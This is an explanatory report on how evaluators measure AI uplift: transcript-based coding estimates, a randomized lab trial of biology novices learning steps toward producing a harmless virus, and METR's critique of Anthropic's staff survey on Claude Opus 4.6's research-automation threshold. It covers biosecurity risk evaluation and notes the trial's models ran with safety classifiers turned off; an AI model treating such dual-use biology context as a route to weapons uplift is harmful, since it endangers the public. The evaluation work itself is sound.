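If developers won't work without AI, an evaluator can try to estimate how long the same work would have taken them. Amy Deng of METR tested this in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated

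time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

Deng estimated time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once even if the person was running several agents, which avoids the double counting that affected the trial. The measure is still crude, because someone who types one request and reads the result for half an hour may be credited with only ten minutes, and a single quick reply also counts as ten.

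GPT-4o first shortened each transcript, keeping the code changes, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. Deng instructed GPT-5 to leave out failed and abandoned work, agent setup, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

The highest factor, 11.6, belonged to a person who averaged 2.3 main agents at once and often had more than ten terminal sessions open. This person used Claude Code for over 11 hours on an average active day, which at that factor implies roughly 130 hours of unaided engineering per day. The other six people had factors between 2.1 and 6.3 and mostly worked with one agent at a time. Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng suspects that trials in which developers finish one issue at a time understate what AI can do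 for people who run agents in parallel, but notes that the extra tasks may be worth less.

To check GPT-5's estimates, Deng compared them with 34 made by people. Four staff members estimated the unaided time for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated it for eight from the finished code changes and issue descriptions. On average the model came within a factor of two to three of the human figure, so if a person estimated four hours, the model's estimate might be anywhere from 80 minutes to 12 hours. Deng says this is good enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from 10 or 100, but it isn't good enough to distinguish 1.5 from 3. The human figures were also guesses, since nobody repeated the work without AI. The check therefore shows that the model and people roughly agree on which jobs are big or small, but not whether either's estimates of the hours are accurate.

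Deng calls the result a soft upper bound on uplift, and most of the known errors inflate it. The model usually estimated longer times than the people did. It tended to count a task as successful when the user had quit without complaint, and it could not detect when a new session was a second attempt at an earlier failure. Several staff members also estimated how much Claude Code had sped up a day's tasks, and all of their estimates were below the factor calculated from the transcripts.

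Transcripts also leave out the part of the day spent without AI. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding but no faster during four hours of meetings gets 2.5 times as much done over the day.

A larger problem is that people take on different work when AI makes it easier. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work of relatively little value that people do only because AI has made it easy.

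*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives an example. Writing a document takes an engineer an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. In an eight-hour day with AI, the engineer produces four documents and four code changes. These would have taken 24 hours by hand, so a perfect transcript analysis would report a time saving of a factor of 3. But without AI, the engineer would have produced four documents and 0.8 of a code change that day. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, AI raises it from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a factor of about 2.2. This factor is the value uplift, the increase in what the engineer's whole output is worth. It is well below the time saving, even though the engineer chose sensibly and the measurements were correct.

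### The Codex repository

Epoch AI applied a version of Deng's method to outsiders' work. OpenAI develops its Codex agent in a public repository, where anyone can see the code changes and when programmers made them. Epoch AI collected 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how many hours each change would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It divided those hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change, then totaled them for each person and day.

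In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days contained work that would have taken at least 24 hours unaided, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The earlier figure represents only two of 101 contributor-days. The share was 0.7% and 1.0% in the next two quarters, then rose to 5.1% at the start of 2026, about when Deng's colleagues were producing their transcripts.

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the 24-hour line should make a control arm unnecessary if the models estimate hours accurately. Their estimates agreed much better on which changes were bigger than on how long each would take. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates were double the true values, the 8% of days above the line would represent 12 hours or more of unaided work, which a programmer can do on a long day.

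Epoch AI had no true times to compare its estimates with. METR's check against 34 human estimates does not validate them either, because Epoch AI's models saw the code changes and their descriptions rather than whole transcripts. Epoch AI says the trend is consistent with growing uplift but is not causal evidence of it. It treats the hours as an upper bound on time saved because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The trend is harder to dismiss than the level, since a constant error in the estimates would not by itself produce a rise, but changes in who contributed, how long they worked or what OpenAI needed built could still produce one.

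Larger observational studies replace the control arm with organisations that have not yet adopted AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million records of coding, project tracking and meetings from 718 companies. They compared changes at companies that had adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet done so. Nobody in such a study has to give up AI, but the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so part of the time saved in writing code was lost in checking it. A count of code written, such as the figures Anthropic gives for its own engineers, would not reflect that loss.

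Observational results vary widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's introduction of these tools, cites earlier studies that inferred AI use from traces in public code. Some of these studies found large gains that faded within months, some found no effect, and one found up to 40% more merged pull requests.

### Newer trials and redesigns

In its February 2026 post, METR listed observational data and questionnaires as options, and it surveyed technical workers that spring. It also listed several ways to fix the experiment itself, including making the trial short and intense so that people would accept the rules. METR had already helped run a similar event in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted*, more than 100 programmers in 37 teams spent a weekend building software,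 and a random draw decided which teams could use AI. Three teams from each side reached the finals, and a team with AI won. The hackathon suggests that programmers will give up AI for a weekend when there is a $12,500 prize, but six finalists are far too few to estimate AI's effect.

Another option was to give everyone the same task, so that participants couldn't withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. A trial published in January 2026 did this with 52 software engineers learning an unfamiliar Python library. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that the engineers with AI were only marginally faster and scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, against 67% for those without. Having a group work without AI was feasible because the task was small and new to everyone. The trial provides little evidence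 about experts using agents on their own projects, who were the people METR was losing.

METR also considered assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all their tasks, but expected this to deter even more developers and make effects harder to detect. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that avoided the refusals by recruiting researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Starting in March 2026, Anthropic gave a random 400 of them two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

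People in that control group could still use AI, and 25% of them used it for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those offered Claude Code. The trial therefore measures the effect of being offered Claude Code. Only some people took up the offer, and the effect on those who changed how they worked may be larger. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper. Anthropic separately followed about 250 existing users of coding agents and found that they produced more research than non-users, but they had chosen the tools themselves, so this comparison has the selection effect that random assignment removes. Suitable participants are also becoming harder to find, because regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists in the survey doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October.

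A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests dropping the control arm. Evaluators would estimate once how long each of 50 fixed tasks takes a person without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. They would then pay engineers to do the tasks with each new model, which the post estimates would cost roughly $10,000 per model at about an hour per task. That is cheap, but the times without AI would be estimates, as in Deng's analysis, and an error in them would affect the results for every model tested.

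METR's latest design compares a newer AI with an older one instead of with no AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and because METR compared results after a given amount of human time, it did not need participants to say how long they would have taken otherwise. The pilot covers only one task, and the 1.8 is the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. To learn Fable 5's speedup over no AI, METR would still need to know Opus 4.6's.

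## The 2025 laboratory trial with biology novices

Biology evaluators can partly avoid the problem that damaged METR's late-2025 trial, in which participants refused to work without AI. They mostly want to know whether AI helps beginners, who aren't already used to working with it, and they can supply computers that block it. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the main steps in making a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people who could use the leading AI models completed those steps, compared with five of the 76 who worked without AI.

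### Why evaluators wanted a physical trial

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). This was another test that evaluators could no longer use to put an upper bound on models' abilities. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provided any information about new models' abilities, although a group of harder tasks still distinguished between those models.

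A major fear is that a model could enable an untrained person to make a biological weapon, and written tests leave out much of what that person would have to do. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the details needed to answer them. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, judge whether the advice makes sense, and then carry it out by hand. Some of this requires what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people learn mainly through practice, such as how to recognise by eye whether cells are healthy. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the written tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't make someone a good driver.

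Earlier public experiments had mostly asked people to plan or look up information. The few in a real laboratory had at most ten participants or lasted only a short time, according to Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper that reports the Active Site trial. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

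### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. METR had randomized tasks, but Active Site randomized people because a novice who learned a technique with AI would still know it when later working without AI, and so could not serve as their own comparison.

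Both arms could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours. The internet arm, the control, could use search engines, scientific papers and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. The AI arm could also use models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests turned off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before random assignment.

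The participants had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus in cells, and measuring an amount of RNA. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

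The primary outcome, which Active Site registered before the trial, was success at all three middle tasks, because someone who fails any of them cannot make a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had AI. After the trial, the researchers lowered the standard for virus production because the original was unrealistic with the small quantities of material supplied. They did so before learning who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either arm.

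Everyone had the same tasks, so participants could not withhold any, as METR's participants had. Only four of the 76 people in the internet arm reported sometimes using AI tools, which was against the rules, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

### Results by task

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
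| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where a lead at least this large for the AI arm would occur by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

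Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture rates were 80% with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which made it more likely that at least one result would look significant by chance. The result is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that AI helped with cell culture.

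The apparent gain in virus production comes partly from the gain in cell culture, which people had to pass before they could try to produce the virus. Among those who passed, 14 of 53 people with AI produced the virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 in the internet arm (21%). That gap is smaller than the one between all participants in each arm (18% and 12%).

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so a few extra people who get started can put one group ahead at every later step. In a model that accounted for this ordering, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

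Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those in the internet arm, who had no AI, became more convinced that it would have helped. A survey of the internet arm at the end would therefore have given a more favourable picture of AI than a survey of the people who had used it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

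### Why so few successes make a weak comparison

With only nine successes in total, one or two people can change which group has the higher success rate. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised its rate from 5.2% to 7.8%, above the internet arm's 6.6%. The confidence interval for the primary outcome is therefore very wide, and the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

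Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To compare a success rate of p₁ without AI with a rate of p₂ with it, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers are willing to report an effect that isn't there, and is 1.96 for the conventional 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power they want, and is 0.84 for 80%. The term in square brackets measures the chance variation in people's results. The denominator is the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

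Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people per arm. In the formula, (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the bracketed terms add up to 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025. Active Site had 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other. The next table applies the formula to other pairs of rates, again for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

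| Pair of rates | Without AI | With AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 67 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12% | 27% | 106 |
| Observed in cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 199 |
| A doubling from a low rate | 5% | 10% | 432 |

Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI and needs fewer participants, but detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% would still have required about 340 per arm. The planned size of about 75 per arm was reasonable for the effect the researchers expected, giving 90% power to detect it. The researchers overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help, as did the biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) in a companion survey.

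Hong and colleagues used the success rate in the internet arm to calculate the trial's actual statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting this large and worrying effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

METR puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 430 people in each arm would cost nearly $11 million. Researchers could instead measure outcomes that more people reach, such as single tasks or steps, because a trial of this size can detect a given proportional change more easily when the starting rate is near 50% than when it is near 5%. But success at a single task, such as cell culture, is a less direct measure of whether someone could make a virus.

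After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. The model allowed for differences in ability between participants and assumed that AI's effects on different tasks were related, so the results for each task informed the estimates for the others. For a typical task, it estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in this range.) The probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. Alternative models gave similar pooled estimates, but all of them rely on the five tasks being similar enough to pool. The analysis also deserves less trust than one planned in advance, because it was chosen after the main result was known.

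The trial provides better evidence against a very large effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect lies well outside both intervals. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for their success rate, regardless of the control arm's results. An evaluator could use the top of that range as an upper bound for mid-2025 models, at least for novices working on these tasks for eight weeks.

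### Wrong plans and unskilled hands

One interpretation of the trial was that the need for laboratory skill protects against misuse, because AI can provide instructions but not hands-on practice. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND challenged this interpretation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reconstructed participants' timelines and studied their conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task.

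Before doing any laboratory work on that task, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to combine and how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

Many of the 56 had in fact requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt:

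- 33 of the 60 used the right pieces of DNA.
- 29 of those 33 also used a suitable method of joining them.
- 12 of those 29 succeeded.

The success rate at the laboratory step was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with the 12 out of 56, or 21%, implied by the original count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked at any skill level. Rodriguez and colleagues consider 41% an upper bound, because people who chose the wrong DNA might also have been worse in the laboratory.

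If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The AI arm's success rate on DNA assembly would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the internet arm. This rough estimate assumes that everyone was as capable in the laboratory as the 29, so it is probably too optimistic.

The conversations suggest that the models were a source of the bad plans. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that the mid-2025 models performed much worse than newer models when prompts were poorly written. Hong and colleagues had already noticed models suggesting wrong DNA sequences and materials. In the original trial, participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those in the internet arm but were no more likely to request the right ones.

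These counts cover only the AI arm, so they show where its members failed but not whether they chose the wrong DNA more or less often than people without AI. They therefore do not provide a new estimate of uplift. Hands-on skill also remains part of the explanation, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, though some of them may have run out of time.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further, arguing that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills and that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on people's inexperience. The cell culture result partly supports their argument, since more than half of the internet arm succeeded at a task the trial's researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. The low success rates in DNA assembly and virus production are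 evidence against it.

### What carries over to current models

Participants mostly used the best models available in June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper came out in February 2026.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that recent models consistently matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented computer tasks in assembling viral DNA. SecureBio also found that a pre-release model beat every score it had previously recorded on the Virology Capabilities Test, a demanding written test. These results make it likely that fewer novices would start with an unworkable plan, though they do not show how many would succeed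 with the newer models. The upper bound of 13% for mid-2025 models should therefore not be applied to current ones. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a problem could have helped the model diagnose it. The trial doesn't settle whether heavier use led to more success. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, but the confidence interval runs from somewhat lower odds of success for heavier users to much higher odds.

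The internet arm's results should stay useful longer, since they don't depend on any AI model. They show roughly how often beginners complete these tasks in eight weeks with ordinary online resources, and Active Site presents the trial as a baseline for later ones. Researchers can use those rates to choose a better sample size for the next trial. Comparing a new AI group with the 2025 internet group would be riskier, because the recruits, the laboratory and the material available online might all have changed. Randomly assigning new participants to both groups would rule out those changes as explanations for any difference between them.

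### Larger effects on written and computer-based tasks

Trials in which people write plans or answer questions have found much larger effects from recent models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Opus 4 was also one of the models in Active Site's trial, so part of the difference between the two results must come from the tasks and how evaluators scored them. However, trials of written tasks that RAND and OpenAI published in 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from the weaker models of the time.

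The most direct comparison is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which came out in the same month as Active Site's paper. ("In silico" means on a computer.) *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two the most rigorous attempts so far to empirically test the biosecurity risk from AI. The computer-based study used eight benchmarks. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each.

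Scale Labs, the AI research group that ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, reports that novices with AI consistently did better than those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several of the benchmarks. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the headline result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with novices at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4. Both numbers are far above Active Site's estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

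One reason for the gap is that a model can do nearly all of a written task by itself. A novice can copy its answer and get full marks without understanding it, so a written trial largely measures how well the model does on the test. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the steps themselves, even if their instructions were perfect, and unlimited attempts gave those in the internet arm a chance to learn from their mistakes.

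Ratios also depend on the starting rate. Someone who goes from 5% to 17% on a hard test has more than tripled their score. In cell culture, 55% of the internet arm succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. Comparing ratios across trials with such different starting rates exaggerates the difference between them.

Written tasks also make it easier to get precise results, because each person can answer many questions, whereas the laboratory trial's main outcome was one success or failure per person. But with ten people answering the written questions, a few unusually good or bad users of AI could have strongly influenced the average, however many questions each person answered.

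Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. The computer-based study supports the claim that novices with AI can produce much better answers to biology questions. Active Site's trial supports a claim about practical work, but only in an already equipped laboratory, with materials supplied and the work divided into separate tasks. Neither study tested how someone would obtain the equipment and materials or combine all the steps. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, likewise distinguishes what biosecurity evaluations measure from an estimate of real-world risk.

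Computer work and laboratory work are also less separate than the contrast between the two trials suggests. Choosing the DNA was a computer task within the laboratory trial, and 27 of the 60 people in the AI arm who got that far used the wrong pieces. A benchmark question gives a model all the information it needs, but these novices had to work out what to tell the model and whether to believe its reply. A trial on a computer could test that part of the work at much lower cost, as long as participants write their own prompts rather than pass on a prepared question.

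## Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6

Active Site finished its laboratory trial in August 2025 and published the results six months later. AI companies release models faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees to judge whether the new model could automate a research job. METR later agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the survey was weak evidence for it.

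### The decision at stake

The question came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that sets its capability thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 stresses that doing most of the job's short tasks is not enough, because the job also requires reliable work over long periods.

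A model above the threshold might speed up AI development so much that Anthropic could not assess and limit the risks quickly enough. The policy therefore calls for strong security, which Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case explaining how the company has addressed the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Anthropic had promised in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 to write such a case for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to depend on a difficult judgment about the threshold. Deciding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would therefore have changed little about the release. The decision would have mattered more for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, which rates the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low" because the model's abilities are too limited.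 Anthropic wrote there that if it became less confident about those limits, its risk reports would have to be more comprehensive.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic had set cutoff scores on its automated tests, below which it could safely say that a model had not reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of them. In one test, a model has to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. On a set of scaled-down research projects, it scored 0.61, just above the cutoff of 0.6.

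The model still failed some tests. When asked to write a compiler, for example, it passed 66% of the harder checks, against a target of 90%. Anthropic nevertheless considered the tests largely saturated and expected to stop using them. It also looked at how staff used Claude Code and found a significant number of research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

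However, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the survey. It thought measuring a model's effect on real work inside the company might be more efficient and accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi responded "Yikes" to this reliance on employees' opinions, but thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards and that other companies' systems were worse.

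### The survey about Opus 4.5

Anthropic had surveyed its staff about earlier models, including Opus 4.5 in November 2025. For the Opus 4.5 survey, it recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, kept notes and transcripts, and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher.

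Half of the 18 reported that they were at least twice as productive. The median gain was 100% and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the output without AI. Two described Claude, with substantial caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, but Anthropic reported that none of the 18 believed it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could fully automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below a factor of three. This rule was lenient, since eight of the 18 participants could have answered yes and the first condition would still have been met. Using the median also made the difference between passing and failing, because the mean was above three, though the median is usually the better summary when one or two people give very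 high estimates.

### Sixteen answers and five follow-ups

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the numerical rule and deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so surveying only them could exaggerate what a model can do across the company. But people who rarely use a model know less about its abilities. Anthropic said it would eventually like to survey a wider range of staff and weigh both problems.

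Reported productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to 8 times the output without AI. The median was again 100%, but the mean fell to 152%, probably because different people took part, since Opus 4.6 was the stronger model in almost all respects. The mean also depends heavily on one person's answer of 700%. Without it, the mean would be about 115%, assuming all 16 gave a figure.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Several of the other five seemed to contradict themselves. For instance, some also thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help.

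Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives both their first answers and this explanation, but in the risk report Anthropic wrote only that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Anthropic could have made its case without that summary. It had expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers, from most or all areas of research, and five out of 16 arguably fell short of that. Participants also thought that the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and with some guidance it had sometimes done a week's entry-level work in less than a day. But they agreed that it struggled to revise plans when it learned something new, keep track of large codebases, and manage a week of ambiguous work by itself.

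### METR's objections

In May 2026, METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR rated each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem creates meaningful doubt about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. METR rated none of the problems as critical.

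| Problem with the survey | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| People are poor at judging how AI affects their work | Significant |
| The published summary counts a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people who gave higher answers | Minor |
| The title and wording may push people toward lower answers | Minor |
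| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The risk report leaves out the word "modest" | Minor |

### What "under 50%" leaves open

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." An employee who thought a replacement practically impossible had to choose the same answer as one who gave it a 49% chance. If pᵢ is the probability that respondent i had in mind, this answer means only that 0 ≤ pᵢ < 0.5. The average of 16 such probabilities is

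p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆) / 16

which is at least 0 and less than 0.5. Sixteen people who all thought 1% would average 1%, and 16 who all thought 49% would average 49%. Eight at 5% and eight at 45% would average 25%. The survey results would look identical in all three cases, and they would still look identical with 1,600 respondents.

Multiplying the 16 employees' answers to get a small probability would also be wrong, because they were all judging the same event. One half to the 16th power, or about 1 in 65,000, is the chance that 16 independent events with even odds all happen.

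The same arithmetic shows how much the follow-up could change the average. Suppose "unlikely" means 0% to just under 50%, "likely" means 50% to 100%, and "already possible" means 100%. The first answers then imply an average between about 22%, or (11 × 0 + 3 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 16, and about 66%, or (11 × 50 + 3 × 100 + 2 × 100) / 16. If all five moved to "unlikely," the range becomes 0% to just under 50%. A reader of the risk report would not know that the first answers ruled out an average near zero.

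Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model lacked the capability to replace a researcher. A capable model might still do no harm, so a 40% chance of that capability would not mean a 40% chance of catastrophe, but Anthropic's argument still required evidence that the capability was very unlikely. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)," or letting people enter any percentage. If all 16 had chosen an answer of under 1%, the survey would at least have shown that the staff were confident.

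### Following up in one direction

METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Contacting only the people with higher answers can distort the result even without any pressure. Suppose four of 16 people think the model could replace a researcher. Two of the four misread the question and answer "unlikely," and two of the other 12 misread it and answer "likely." The errors cancel, so the form correctly shows four people who think it likely. The company then contacts those four, and the two who misread the question correct their answers. The count drops to two, half the true number, because nobody has contacted the two who made the opposite mistake.

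Anthropic said that some of the five had answered a different question. Some of the other 11 may have done the same, perhaps with a harder threshold in mind than the real one. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by clarifying the question and asking all 16 again. Following up was reasonable in itself, since the contradictory answers suggested that people had misunderstood something.

Anthropic told METR in correspondence that, even after the follow-up, one of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, explaining that this person "was clearly answering something different." METR considered the published wording, "None of the participants," inaccurate. It proposed reporting that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. In its announcement of the review, METR (2026) says the published wording counted a missing response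 as a negative one. The missing response matters because the published claim was that nobody disagreed, though it would hardly have changed an average.

### Wording, sample size and judgment

Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in the opening line that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4. ASL-4 is the next tier of safeguards in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. METR did not think it inappropriate to tell staff the survey's purpose, but found it plausible that this made them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out.

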